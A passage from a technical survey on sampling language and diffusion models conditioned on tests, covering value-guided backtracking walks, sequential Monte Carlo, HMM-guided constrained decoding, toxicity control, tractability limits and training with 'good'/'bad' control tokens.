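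In the example with the late estimate, this rule lets VGB use the delayed information. Its next move deletes the last bit 65% of the time if that bit is a 0, and 41% of the time if it is a 1. VGB therefore tends to remove zeros, although it had no reason to prefer either bit when it wrote them.

We can show that the final proportions are correct by giving the link between u and ua the weight p(ua) · V̂(ua), where p(ua) is the probability that the base model's output begins with ua. At each prefix, VGB chooses among the links in proportion to their weights. Suppose the probability that the walk is at each prefix is proportional to the total weight of that prefix's links. Then moves from u to ua are exactly as frequent as moves back, so these probabilities stay the same. A finished output x has only one link, with weight p(x) · V̂(x). V̂(x) is 1 if x passes the actual test and 0 if it fails,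 because the sampler can run that test on finished outputs. So once the walk has settled, it visits finished outputs in exactly the proportions of p(x | G), and errors in V̂ for unfinished outputs affect only how long the walk takes.

The method generalises a random walk that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum published in 1989 for problems such as SAT. Their walk uses solution counts where this method uses values. Earlier ways of turning approximate counts into samples needed errors small enough not to accumulate, but the walk can work with estimates that are off by a factor of 2.

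The main theorem about VGB assumes that the test on finished outputs is exact and that V̂ is within a factor of 1 + ε of V at every prefix. The walk then comes within total variation distance δ of the conditional distribution, among finished outputs, after a number of moves of order

D² · (1 + ε)⁴ · log(1/δ),

leaving out smaller logarithmic factors. Being wrong by a factor of 2 therefore multiplies the bound by only 16. The chance that the walk ends on a finished output is at least 1/(8(1 + ε)D), so restarts raise the total to order D³. A known modification, which makes the walk linger at finished outputs, brings this back to D².

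The number of moves still grows as D² with a perfect estimate, because V(u) then equals the average of V(ua) over the next token. Deleting and appending are therefore equally likely, and the length of the text goes up and down at random. Reaching 500 tokens takes 250,000 moves on average, not counting pauses, compared with 500 for the next-token rule. VGB is worth the extra moves only if the errors in V̂ would otherwise build up.

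Rohatgi and colleagues also prove a theorem that requires no exact final test and needs estimates to be accurate only on average, over prefixes of outputs from the target distribution. The bound on the number of moves rises to order D⁵, and the guarantee is weaker. It ensures only that all but a fraction δ of the target's outputs keep at least a fraction δ/(48D(1 + ε)²) of their proper probability. For D = 500, ε = 1 and δ = 0.1, the fraction kept could be as low as about one in a million. The theorem shows that errors need not grow exponentially with length, but it gives no useful assurance about a system of that size.

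Two papers extend the approach. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) shows that VGB belongs to a wider family of random walks that may return to earlier states. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) adapts VGB to models that fill in tokens in any order, where VGB can also start from a finished text and repair it. The walk still settles quickly when the value estimates are off by a large factor.

### Deleting tokens in experiments

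Botta and colleagues had earlier tested a simpler rule. When a trained verifier rejects a prefix, the sampler erases the last few tokens and rewrites them with the model's most likely choices, up to a fixed number of times. This can find passing outputs, but it distorts their relative probabilities.

The first test used a small model that completes strings of brackets, on prefixes where it had made mistakes. The verifier was a single layer on top of the model's internal representations, trained on 792 strings. With up to four erasures of six tokens each, the share of correct completions rose from 33% to 92%. On 10,000 new prompts of an unfamiliar kind, four erasures of four tokens reduced errors from 462 to 200. Excluding the model's least likely tokens at each step, without a verifier, reduced errors to 240, and combining the two methods reduced them to 179.

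The gain was smaller when CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter model, wrote test cases for a Python function. With a trained verifier, the share of requested test cases that were correct and distinct rose from 66.0% (standard error 4.2 points) to 71.4% (standard error 1.1 points). With a flawless rule-based verifier, the share was 71.9%. The trained verifier was therefore nearly as good as a perfect one, and the remaining errors came from something else, probably the model itself.

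Rohatgi and colleagues tested whether VGB produces passing outputs in more accurate proportions. On twelve bracket openings of a kind rare in the model's training data, VGB came closer to the conditional distribution, by an approximate measure, than token-by-token sampling with the same value estimate, except in the first few rounds of training that estimate. VGB also used fewer model calls than rejection sampling. On Python test cases, VGB's error in the distribution of lengths was 24% lower than that of token-by-token sampling, but the two methods were about equal in the types of object tested and the number of distinct cases.

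They also tried VGB without training any estimate, using it to write a 32-token sentence that avoids the letter e. They set V̂ to 0 if an e had appeared and otherwise to α^k, where k is the number of tokens still to come and α is a constant below 1. The choice of α doesn't affect token masking, because α cancels in the next-token rule, but it does affect how often VGB deletes a token. If the base model puts a share s of its next-token probability on tokens without an e, VGB deletes the last token with probability α/(α + s). With α = 0.6, that is 40% when s = 0.9 and 86% when s = 0.1, so VGB is more likely to back out of phrases that nearly require an e, such as the start of a common word that contains one. Over a wide range of α, a larger model gave VGB's sentences higher probability than those from token masking, and GPT-4o-mini more often judged VGB's more coherent.

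These experiments stopped the walk at its first finished output to save time. The theorem doesn't cover this shortcut, which can bias the result when V̂ is wrong. Even with the shortcut, VGB generally took more computation than token-by-token sampling.

### Many drafts at once

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) deals with errors by keeping many unfinished outputs, called particles, at the same time. It repeats three operations until all N particles are complete.

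1. Extend every particle by one token from the base model.
2. Give each particle the weight V̂(new prefix) / V̂(old prefix).
3. Draw N particles from the current ones, with replacement and with probability proportional to weight. Promising drafts are copied and poor ones disappear.

*Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Tan and colleagues, 2023) applied this to large language models, using about as much computation as beam search, a standard method that keeps the highest-scoring drafts.

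SMC can correct the proportions even with a verifier that gives only a yes or no, because the rate at which particles fail supplies the missing information about how likely a pass is. In one example, an 11-bit string passes if it begins with 1 or is all zeros, and SMC starts with 1,000 particles. After one bit, about 500 begin with 0. At the next bit, half of those get a 1 and so have weight zero, while all the particles that begin with 1 survive. Resampling then leaves about 333 that begin with 0 and 667 that begin with 1. The odds of an opening 0 halve at each of the ten bits after the first, ending at the correct value of 1 to 1,024.

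As N grows, the output distribution approaches the target, provided V̂ is positive wherever a pass is possible and the final weights use the true test. A better V̂ reduces the number of particles needed. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) calls such estimates twist functions and proves that the best ones are proportional to V. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) notes that V is generally intractable and that a twist can be designed by hand, for instance to favour drafts that already contain words typical of the grammatical construction a teacher wants.

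SMC also estimates Z, by multiplying together the average weight at each step. This estimate is correct on average for any V̂ and any N. That doesn't conflict with the hardness of computing Z, because the estimate may be zero in almost every run and enormous in the rest. The sample is still biased when N is finite, as *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) points out for the simpler method that weights only complete texts.

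Zhao and colleagues use the estimates of Z to check how closely a sampler's output matches the target. Over ordinary runs, the average logarithm of the estimate is at most log Z. Over runs that must keep one exact sample from the target among their particles, the average is at least log Z. The gap between the two averages is an upper bound on the sum of the KL divergences in both directions between the sampler's output and the target. A developer can therefore put an upper limit on how far a sampler is from true conditioning, but only for conditions mild enough that an exact sample can be obtained by some other means.

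Loula and colleagues combined SMC with token masking and slower checks, such as running unfinished code, on four tasks: data-science code, database queries, inferring goals, and designing molecules. With this method, small open models outperformed models more than eight times larger. SMC also did better than methods that apply the checks only at the end, while using a fifth to a tenth as many particles. The methods whose outputs were closest to the target distribution in KL divergence also performed best.

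### What the guarantees for SMC require

Until recently, SMC had few guarantees for a finite number of particles. Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, prove that the total variation distance from the target is at most

√( D² · C_step · (χ + 1) / N ).

Here χ bounds the error in V̂ at every length. The error is the average, over the target's prefixes, of each prefix's probability under the target divided by its probability under the distribution V̂ implies, minus 1. The guarantee therefore needs V̂ to be accurate only on average, but that average is over prefixes of outputs that pass. With D = 500, C_step = 2 and χ = 1, the guarantee requires N = 100 million particles for a distance of 0.1. Fewer would probably be enough in most cases, but the number must still grow with D. Even with a perfect V̂, SMC needs at least on the order of √D particles, because resampling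 discards some good drafts by chance at every step.

Golowich and colleagues remove this last problem by accepting or rejecting each extension without comparing it with other particles. One particle is then enough if the estimate is perfect. They prove that if the estimate is imperfect, any method that never uses later estimates to revise earlier choices needs a number of particles that grows with the output's length. This number grows extremely slowly, and their formula, log D / (4 log log D), where D is the length in tokens, is below 2 even for a million tokens.

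SMC can run faster than VGB on parallel hardware because all its particles can advance together. Its running time grows in proportion to D, whereas VGB makes at least D² moves one after another. But SMC can't recover a discarded draft. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) notes that resampling also reduces variety, since many survivors are copies of the same draft, and adds random revisions to restore variety.

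Golowich and colleagues ran SMC with 32 particles on mathematics problems, using a published model that scores partial solutions as V̂, and it matched or beat best-of-32 on the vast majority of them. But when they varied how sharply the scores separated good from bad partial solutions, settings with a larger error χ often gave higher accuracy. In an artificial task where they could measure the distance to the target, a more accurate V̂ did reduce that distance, as the theory predicts. The mathematics results probably differ because solving a problem takes only one correct answer. A V̂ that scores too harshly can eliminate wrong solutions early while also losing many right ones, which distorts the proportions of different solutions without lowering accuracy. Benchmarks of this sort are therefore weak evidence of whether a method would reproduce a conditioned assistant.

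| Method | What it needs | What it guarantees | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token masking | A check for rules already broken | No rule broken, if it finishes | Wrong proportions; dead ends |
| Yes-or-no verifier, token by token | Exact knowledge of which prefixes can still pass | A passing output | Wrong proportions |
| Next-token rule with V̂ | An estimate of V | Exact if V̂ = V; distance at most 2Dε for one-step error ε | Small errors add up with length |
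| VGB | V̂ within a constant factor of V at every prefix; exact final test | Any desired accuracy in order D² to D³ moves | Slow; gets stuck where V̂ is far too low |
| SMC | V̂ accurate on average over the target's prefixes; moderate C_step | Distance shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N | Discards good drafts for good; may need very many particles |

### How good must the estimate be?

Zhu and Lu give a stricter answer than the theorem about VGB seems to. They prove that if the one-step inconsistency of V̂ can be as large as ε, then in some cases every algorithm needs time of order (1 + ε)^(2D/3). For 500 tokens (D = 500), this expression is about 2 at ε = 0.2% and about 6 × 10^13 at ε = 10%. SMC runs in polynomial time if ε is at most of order 1/D.

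VGB tolerates much larger one-step errors because its theorem limits the total error at each prefix instead. One-step errors of 10% in the same direction can compound to a factor of 10^20 over 500 tokens, and no algorithm can make good use of such an estimate. If the errors cancel out, the estimate remains useful. In the example with the late estimate, the one-step error reaches 86%, but V̂ is always within a factor of 2 of V, so VGB samples correctly in polynomial time. A developer therefore has to worry mainly about errors that accumulate.

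Ordinary training doesn't guarantee that the judge's estimates, V̂, are accurate enough to guide sampling. It minimises average squared error over the base model's outputs. If one in a million of these outputs passes, a judge that always estimates zero has an average squared error of at most one in a million, yet is useless for sampling. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can succeed in general when the only guarantee is a small additive error in V̂, or a small relative error on average over the base model's outputs. The estimates have to be accurate on prefixes of passing outputs, which appear least often in the training data. Rohatgi and colleagues leave open when standard training achieves this.

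One remedy is to train on passing outputs directly. Zhao and colleagues propose contrastive twist learning, which raises V̂ on prefixes of outputs from the target distribution and lowers it on prefixes that the current V̂ favours. Rejection sampling can supply the training examples if passing outputs are common enough. Otherwise, they have to come from SMC with the current V̂, so their quality depends on the estimate that training is meant to improve.

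## Which models and which conditions stay tractable?

Samplers usually have to estimate V because they can't compute it exactly. For some combinations of model and test, though, a short program can compute the exact value. Neither a simple model nor a simple test is enough on its own. With a test of output length, Z is #P-hard to compute for Pachet and Roy's formula model but easy to compute for a model that only flips fair coins. The coin-flipping model becomes hard to condition if the test is a knapsack problem.

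### Conditions that the opening decides

If a test depends only on the first k tokens, V is fixed at 0 or 1 after those tokens, so a sampler can draw k-token openings until one passes and then let the model continue freely. With k = 5, a failed attempt wastes five tokens instead of a whole reply. For k = 1, even token masking is exact. If the test rules out replies that begin with "Sure", deleting that token from the possible first tokens and rescaling the rest gives the true conditional distribution, because V is 1 after every token that remains.

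Such conditions achieve little on their own, since a reply that doesn't open with "Sure" can still give dangerous advice later.

### A table of future outcomes

A hidden Markov model (HMM) generates text one token at a time, and its only memory is which of h hidden states it is in. At each step, it picks its next state at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state, and then writes a token with probabilities that depend only on the new state.

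A deterministic finite automaton is a test with a small memory. Each token a moves it from its current state s to a next state δ(s, a), and the text passes if the final state is on a list of accepting states. A set of texts that such an automaton can recognise is called a regular language. The texts that contain a given phrase form a regular language, and so do the texts that are exactly twelve tokens long.

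If the model is an HMM and the test is a finite automaton, then everything relevant about a prefix is in the pair (z, s), where z is the model's hidden state and s is the automaton's state. Let W_t(z, s) be the probability that a text of n tokens ends up passing, given this pair after t tokens. Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, compute it backwards from the end:

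W_n(z, s) = 1 if s is accepting, and 0 otherwise;

W_t(z, s) = Σ_z′ P(z′ | z) · Σ_a P(a | z′) · W_{t+1}(z′, δ(s, a)).

The hidden state is unknown during generation, but the tokens so far give it a probability distribution, so

V(x_≤t) = Σ_z P(z | x_≤t) · W_t(z, s_t).

One example is a model with two hidden states, calm and heated, that writes only the letters *a* and *b*. It always writes *a* when calm, and writes *a* or *b* with equal probability when heated. At each step it switches state with probability 0.2. The test bans the string *bb*, so the automaton only has to track whether the last letter was *b* and whether *bb* has already appeared. The table shows the probability of finishing without *bb*.

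| Hidden state, last letter | 0 letters left | 1 left | 2 left | 3 left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, not *b* | 1 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.912 |
| Heated, not *b* | 1 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.768 |
| Heated, *b* | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.528 |

The calm state always produces *a*, so the last letter is never *b* in that state, and it needs only one row. Each column is computed from the one to its left. For example, with one letter left after a *b*, the next letter is *b* with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the probability that it is not *b* is 0.6.

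If the model is heated just before it begins a three-letter text, Z = 0.768. The base model opens with *b* 40% of the time, while the conditioned model does so with probability 0.4 × 0.6 / 0.768, or about 31%. Token masking would leave the probability at 40%, since a single *b* breaks no rule.

Filling the table takes on the order of n · m · h² steps, where n is the number of tokens, m is the number of transitions in the automaton and h is the number of hidden states. With 100 tokens, 900 transitions and 32,768 hidden states, this is about 10^14, far fewer than the number of possible continuations. A small automaton can add little to the running time. In one timing run from *Exact Constrained Decoding for Sequence Models* (2026), exact decoding from a constrained HMM took 1.36 times as long as decoding from a plain one, on sequences of 800 steps.

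### When the automaton gets too big

Some tests that are easy to state need an enormous deterministic automaton. To check whether the fiftieth token from the end is a keyword, the automaton must track which of the last fifty tokens were keywords, which takes about 2^50 states. A nondeterministic automaton can have several possible next states, and it accepts a text if any path ends in an accepting state. It needs only about fifty states for this test, because one path can start counting at each keyword.

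The table then counts a text once for every accepting path, which gives too much weight to texts with many paths. Counting each text only once is #P-complete, so Sun and Meel (2026) use an approximation in *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs*. They put the automaton's states in a fixed order and assign each text to a single path, the one that takes the earliest workable state at every step. Their program, NFA-LM, keeps random samples of passing endings and discards copies that arrive by any other path. It runs in time polynomial in n, m, h and 1/ε, and with high probability its estimates of V for the HMM are within a factor of 1 ± ε.

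Sun and Meel prove that the sampler's total variation distance from exact HMM guidance is at most nε, where n is the number of tokens and ε is the relative error allowed in each estimate. Their experiments used ε = 0.1 and texts of up to 64 tokens, so the bound could reach 6.4, which is uninformative because the distance never exceeds 1. But in the 232 of 500 cases where they could compute the exact values in time, the worst relative error was only about 0.3%. If that held for every prefix, the distance would be at most about 0.2.

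A test that must handle nesting of unlimited depth, as in arbitrary JSON data or computer code, requires a context-free language rather than a regular one. A polynomial-time algorithm can also approximate the number of texts that pass such a test. But Sun and Meel note that the best known running time grows as n^57, so the computation would be impractical even for a ten-token text.

### A simple test doesn't make up for a complicated model

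Pachet and Roy's length test is regular, since an automaton can recognise texts of a given length by counting. The automaton's state captures everything about a prefix that matters to the test, but the table must also track everything about the prefix that affects the model's predictions. Whether their formula model stops depends on the entire truth assignment, so the table needs up to 2^m rows for m variables. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, can treat every prefix differently, so its table would be as large as the tree of continuations it was meant to replace.

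For ordinary neural language models, it remains easy to tell whether a prefix can still lead to a pass, as long as the test is regular. These models give every token a positive probability, so the answer depends only on the test's automaton. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, use this to build a mask that accounts for the number of tokens left. Under standard masking, a model can keep opening brackets until it has no room to close them. When Llama-3.1-8B had to write function calls in JSON, its output was valid about 95% of the time with standard masking and 100% with the new mask, which made generation only 10% slower than with no constraint. The new mask guarantees a pass, but as with any yes-or-no verifier, the passing outputs can still appear in the wrong proportions.

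### Taking V from a simpler model

An HMM is a poor language model. Its hidden state is the only link between past and future, so a model with 32,768 states can carry at most 15 bits of information from one token to the next. It can still be useful as a rough guide to the future. Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2023), in *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation*, introduced a method called GeLaTo that trains an HMM on text sampled from a language model and then draws each token with probability proportional to

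p(x_i | x_<i) · V_HMM(x_≤i).

The language model keeps the text fluent, and the HMM estimates how likely each token is to lead to a pass. Developers train the HMM once, without reference to any test, so a new test requires only a new automaton, whereas a trained verifier needs new training data for each test. The output always passes as long as the HMM gives some probability to a passing continuation, because V_HMM is zero for tokens that make passing impossible.

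GeLaTo handled only required keywords. Its successor, Ctrl-G (Zhang, Kung and colleagues), accepts any deterministic automaton as a constraint. HMMs belong to a larger family, probabilistic circuits, whose sums and products are arranged so that a program can add up the probabilities of all continuations without listing them.

Ctrl-G worked well when a model had to insert a passage into a story using required phrases and keeping to a word limit. A 7-billion-parameter model with a 2-billion-parameter HMM met the constraints 100% of the time, compared with 36% for GPT-4 from instructions alone. Human raters, who did not know the constraints, gave its insertions an average of 3.67 out of 5, against 3.44 for GPT-4. On story continuation, they rated GPT-4's text higher (4.40 against 4.08), but GPT-4 met the constraints only 57% of the time.

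Newer models also miss many constraints when given only instructions. Sun and Meel ran 500 tasks with conditions that are hard for deterministic automata, and GPT-5.6 Luna met 61% of them. The table shows the results for a much smaller model, Gemma-4-E2B, with a limit of 256 seconds per task.

| Method | Tasks passed | Average time | Quality of passing texts (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 45% | 1.0 s | 2.70 |
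| Token masking | 100% | 2.5 s | 1.84 |
| Ctrl-G (exact V for the HMM) | 43% | 156 s | 2.71 |
| NFA-LM (approximate V for the HMM) | 100% | 28.5 s | 2.48 |

Token masking produces low-quality text because the endings don't fit. In one task, a keyword had to appear on both sides of the word "and". The model with token masking finished a sentence about an actress curling her hair, wrote "end" 46 times, and added "and uses" just before the length limit. NFA-LM wrote an ordinary sentence with "uses" in both halves.

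Ctrl-G probably has a higher quality score because it ran out of time or memory on the larger automata, so its average covers easier tasks. Sun and Meel attribute the higher score to Ctrl-G's exact values of V, but an error of 0.3% in V seems too small to lower the quality of the text noticeably.

### What error does the surrogate introduce?

All these guarantees are relative to the HMM. Sun and Meel state that they do not bound the gap between V for the HMM and V for the language model, and that gap determines how close the output is to true conditioning.

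An HMM that fits the language model well on average may still fit it poorly under rare conditions. If the KL divergence from the language model to the HMM is K, and a condition has probability Z under the language model, the chain rule for KL guarantees only that the divergence between their conditional distributions is at most K/Z. With K = 10 and Z = 0.001, this bound is 10,000. In GeLaTo's experiments, however, text quality rose steadily as the HMM's fit improved during training.

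If a language model has learned to include the keywords listed in its prompt, an HMM trained on general text will underestimate the chance that they appear, and so steer the output toward them too strongly. For such models, GeLaTo replaces the formula above with a weighted average of the language model's and the HMM's log-probabilities, with a weight that has to be tuned.

Dang and colleagues correct the HMM's errors with sequential Monte Carlo. They use the HMM only to propose tokens and then reweight the drafts by the language model's probabilities, so a poor HMM slows convergence but does not change the target distribution. On the function-calling task, the share of correct calls depended on the number of drafts and the size of the HMM.

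| Method | 2 drafts | 16 drafts | Time per token relative to unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token masking | 68.2% | 69.7% | 1.1 |
| HMM with 1,024 states | 68.6% | 71.5% | 3.1 |
| HMM with 16,384 states | 69.2% | 71.6% | 10.2 |

With enough drafts, the small HMM was almost as good as one sixteen times larger. With only one draft, there is nothing to resample, so the HMM's errors remain. In a test on 500 database queries, HMM guidance did worse than token masking with one draft (56.2% correct against 59.8%) but better with four (67.9% against 65.4%). Differences this small could be partly due to chance.

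The largest model guided by an HMM in any of these experiments had 8 billion parameters. How well a 15-bit memory can predict the outputs of the strongest current models is an open question.

### Toxicity as a product of word weights

*TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) applies the same idea to a softer condition. Its classifier gives every token a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies the weights to estimate the probability that a text is non-toxic. The backward recursion still works, but it computes the expected product of the remaining weights instead of the probability of acceptance. The method has no automaton to track, so it adds only about 10% to generation time.

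Weng and colleagues generated 25 continuations for each prompt in a standard collection and checked whether any was toxic. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 25.4% to 2.6% with GPT-2 Large, which matched reinforcement learning, and from 23% to 2% with Gemma-2B. Training the HMM on a tenth as much text raised the Gemma figure to 3%.

The weights work for toxicity because much of it depends on particular words. Even so, Weng and colleagues found that neural classifiers predicted toxicity scores more accurately than products of word weights. Using such a classifier in the recursion would again require summing over every continuation, because the effect of one word on its score can depend on all the others. Word weights could give a good score to polite instructions for poisoning someone, since each word is harmless.

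### Which rewards can steer a diffusion model?

The same question takes a different form for diffusion models, because they output lists of numbers and there are no tokens to track. Gupta and colleagues proved that conditioning these models on noisy measurements is hard in general. In *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards*, Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026) ask which rewards r allow efficient sampling from the tilted distribution p(x) · exp(r(x)), rescaled to sum to one (with β set to 1).

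Linear rewards, r(x) = v · x, always do. Multiplying a bell curve by the exponential of a linear function only shifts the curve, so the score of the tilted distribution is the base model's score at a shifted point plus a constant. With noise level σ, where the noisy image is √(1 − σ²) times the original plus σ times random noise,

tilted score at x = v/√(1 − σ²) + base score at (x + σ²v/√(1 − σ²)).

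Each step therefore needs one call to the base model, however strongly the reward changes the distribution. A plain rejection sampler could need exponentially many draws for the same target.

Quadratic rewards depend on the sign. Let r(x) = ½‖Lx‖², where L is a matrix with k rows, so that the reward grows as x moves away from zero in any of k directions. The Hubbard–Stratonovich transform is an identity that, in one dimension, reads

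exp(s²/2) = average of exp(s · z) over a standard bell curve z.

The algorithm turns the quadratic tilt into a mixture of linear tilts. It lays a grid over the possible values of z, estimates how much weight each value should have, picks one at random and runs the linear sampler. The grid has k dimensions, so the running time is exponential in k but only polynomial in the size of the image. With no limit on k, the problem is NP-hard.

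Sampling can be intractable even when the reward is a negative quadratic in a single direction. Moitra and colleagues prove this using the partition problem, which asks whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. The base model chooses a plus or minus sign for each of d numbers at random, and the reward is −(d + 5) times the square of the signed sum. For the numbers 3, 5 and 8, the choices 3 + 5 − 8 and −3 − 5 + 8 both sum to 0 and have reward 0, while every other choice has a reward of −288 or less. When a solution exists, nearly every sample from the tilted distribution is one, so an efficient sampler would solve an NP-hard problem. The identity for positive quadratics doesn't help here because its counterpart for exp(−s²/2) uses imaginary numbers, so its terms partly cancel and can't serve as probabilities.

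Like the knapsack instances, the hard instances need numbers with many digits. Moitra and colleagues doubt that any algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of these numbers, but they have not ruled one out.

In *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026), they extend the positive result from quadratics to any convex reward that depends on x through k linear measurements. (A convex function curves upwards, so its tangents lie below it.) The algorithm approximates the reward with tangents and combines them into a function G that lies slightly above it. Each tangent is linear, so the tilt by G is a mixture of linear tilts. The sampler draws from this mixture and accepts each draw with probability exp(r − G), which corrects the difference. The number of tangents is at most

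(1 + 4LR)^k,

where L now stands for the steepest slope of the reward and R for the largest size of the measurements. With LR = 5, that is 21 tangents for one measurement, 441 for two, and about 17 trillion for ten.

Both papers assume that the base model's scores are exact. A trained network's scores are accurate mainly near its training data, but the linear sampler evaluates them at shifted points that may be far from that data. Moitra and colleagues leave open the effect of the resulting errors.

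### Changing what "close" means

The tilted distribution is optimal only if KL measures how far the new model has moved from the base model. Moitra and colleagues also consider Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one must move the outputs of one distribution to turn them into those of another. The objective becomes the average reward minus λ times the squared Wasserstein distance. A simple procedure solves it: draw x from the base model and replace it with the point y that maximises

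r(y) − λ‖y − x‖².

If the reward is concave (it curves downwards), this is a standard optimisation problem with efficient algorithms. Negative quadratic rewards, which can be intractable under KL, are concave and so become easy.

| Reward | KL | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Efficient | Efficient |
| Convex, k measurements | Exponential only in k | Exponential only in k |
| Convex quadratic, many directions | Can be intractable | Can be intractable |
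| Concave | Can be intractable in one direction | Efficient |

The gain comes from solving a different problem. In an example from Moitra and colleagues, the base model's outputs are numbers in two equal clusters around −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.7, and the reward is −0.15(x − 2)². Tilting leaves about 11% of the outputs in the left cluster, now centred near −1.5, and puts 89% in the right one. The Wasserstein solution with λ = 0.15 moves every output y to 1 + y/2, so half of the outputs lie around 0 and half around 2.

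The base model puts less than 2% of its outputs within 0.5 of zero, while the Wasserstein solution puts about 42% there. If the clusters were two kinds of photograph, many of the Wasserstein solution's outputs would be blends that match neither. Conditioning appeals to alignment researchers partly because it keeps the relative probabilities that the base model learned, and the Wasserstein solution does not keep them. Applying it to a language model would also require a measure of distance between texts.

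### Which safety tests qualify?

Bans on particular strings fit the theory best. An automaton that detects a phrase needs about one state per token, and a single automaton can detect a list of phrases, although it must also catch every way of splitting a phrase into tokens. Automata can also check formats with a fixed structure, such as a requirement that an AI agent's commands name only approved functions. For an ordinary language model, one can guarantee that every output passes these tests and estimate V with an HMM, though the estimate may be inaccurate.

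A linear score qualifies if it applies to the representation that a diffusion model generates, such as a compressed description of an image. Raising the average score is then easy, but holding it near a set value means using a negative quadratic reward, which can be intractable. Linear probes, which estimate a property such as deception from a language model's internal activations, don't qualify because they are linear in the activations, which are themselves a complicated function of the text.

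Even a simple consistency condition can require too many states to be tractable. Suppose a report states a ten-digit total at the start and has to repeat it correctly at the end. An automaton needs about 10^10 states to remember the number, and an HMM with 32,768 states can carry at most 15 of the roughly 33 bits needed.

Truthfulness is even harder to condition on because it depends on facts outside the text. A developer could condition on a neural classifier's verdict instead, but would then again have to sum over all continuations. The later consequences of an output, such as whether someone exploits a flaw in code, depend on events after the text ends, so no test of the text alone can determine them.

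A simple test can sometimes stand in for a harder property. Zhang, Kung and colleagues used Ctrl-G on 293 school mathematics problems where a model had failed to use all the numbers given, requiring every number to appear in its reasoning. Accuracy rose by 3.4 percentage points to 28.3%, so most answers were still wrong even though the reasoning met the condition.

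## Can training pay the cost in advance?

Rejection sampling, VGB and SMC repeat their extra computation for every output. A developer who needs millions of outputs might do better with amortisation, which means training a new model q once to imitate p(x | G) and then generating from q with no extra computation per output. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) describes turning a model that only scores whole texts into an autoregressive one as "compiling system 2 into system 1". Psychologists use "system 2" for slow, deliberate thinking and "system 1" for fast, automatic thinking.

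For a single base model and a single test, training followed by sampling is itself a conditional sampler. The earlier hardness results therefore apply to the two stages combined, so fast training can't always produce a fast and accurate q unless every problem in NP has a randomised polynomial-time algorithm. Amortisation looks more promising when one very long training run serves every later prompt, but some limits still apply.

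### Reinforcement learning as a fit to a target

Training with a reward and a KL penalty is already a form of amortisation, because raising the score is the same as moving q closer to the tilted distribution p_β. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* identifies this as variational inference, which approximates a hard-to-sample distribution by the closest member of an easier family. Here, the family is every distribution that the given network can express.

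Without the KL penalty, the best strategy is to produce only the output with the highest reward, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. The same paper points out that some methods work well by minimising a divergence without reinforcement learning, and attributes their success to the divergence. It also separates the choice of a target from how well the model approximates it. A model that behaves badly may have the wrong target or approximate the right one poorly, and more training can help only with the second problem.

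The paper does not explain why the average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the base model as training proceeds. Tilting would produce this relationship in a simple case. If rewards under the base model follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, tilting raises the average reward by σ²/β and produces a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²). The gain in reward is therefore σ · √(2 · KL).

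The direction of the divergence determines which errors training tolerates. In the A/B toy model, the conditioned model writes A followed by the safe text 69% of the time and B followed by the safe text 31% of the time. Two imperfect copies of this model score very differently.

| Trained model q | KL(q ‖ target) | KL(target ‖ q) |
|---|---|---|
| Always writes the safe text after A | 0.37 | infinite |
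| Right proportions, but unsafe 1% of the time | infinite | 0.01 |

Reinforcement learning minimises the left-hand divergence, which penalises lost variety only lightly, while fine-tuning on passing samples minimises the right-hand one, which does the same for occasional failures. Because ordinary networks give every token some positive probability, the left-hand divergence is infinite for any strict test, so reinforcement learning needs a soft target, such as p_β.

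### Putting the label first

Event conditioning is hard because a developer can test a text only after the model has generated it. In a training set, the texts already exist, so the developer can test each one and put the result in front of it as a control token, a special token that means "good" or "bad". A model trained on the labelled texts learns the distribution of each kind. If it learns both distributions perfectly, event conditioning becomes prefix conditioning, because prompting the model with the "good" token samples from p(x | G), where p is now the distribution of the training texts.

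Suppose the training texts come from the toy model. Of those labelled good, 69% begin with A, and a network can learn this frequency from examples without computing V. But it still has to learn the ratio of values in the next-token rule, which is how much each token raises or lowers the chance of passing. Some of these relationships are too hard to learn, for example when the text is s and the label is f(s) for a one-way function f.

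In 2023, Tomasz Korbak and colleagues tested control tokens on models with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2. They scored the training text for offensive language, personal information or badly formatted Python code, and put a "good" or "bad" token before each sentence or line. For offensive language, only about the safest 5% of sentences received the "good" token. They then trained the models in the usual way on about 3.3 billion tokens.

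When prompted with the good token, the model produced text with an average offensiveness score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary training. Another language model then wrote prompts designed to provoke bad text and refined them over ten rounds. On offensive language and personal information, the models trained with labels still scored better after ten rounds than the ordinary models did after one. Adding labels only for the last tenth of training worked less well. The labelled models also matched the ordinary ones on a standard test of language understanding.

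The score of 0.0011 is low but not zero, because a label makes bad text less likely but doesn't rule it out. The model has also learned what follows the bad token, and when Korbak and colleagues prompted their models with that token, the models tended to write toxic text.

### Making good behaviour more common in the base model

More recent work tries to change what the base model learns about AI assistants. This raises Z, the share of the base model's outputs that pass, instead of conditioning a fixed model on passing.

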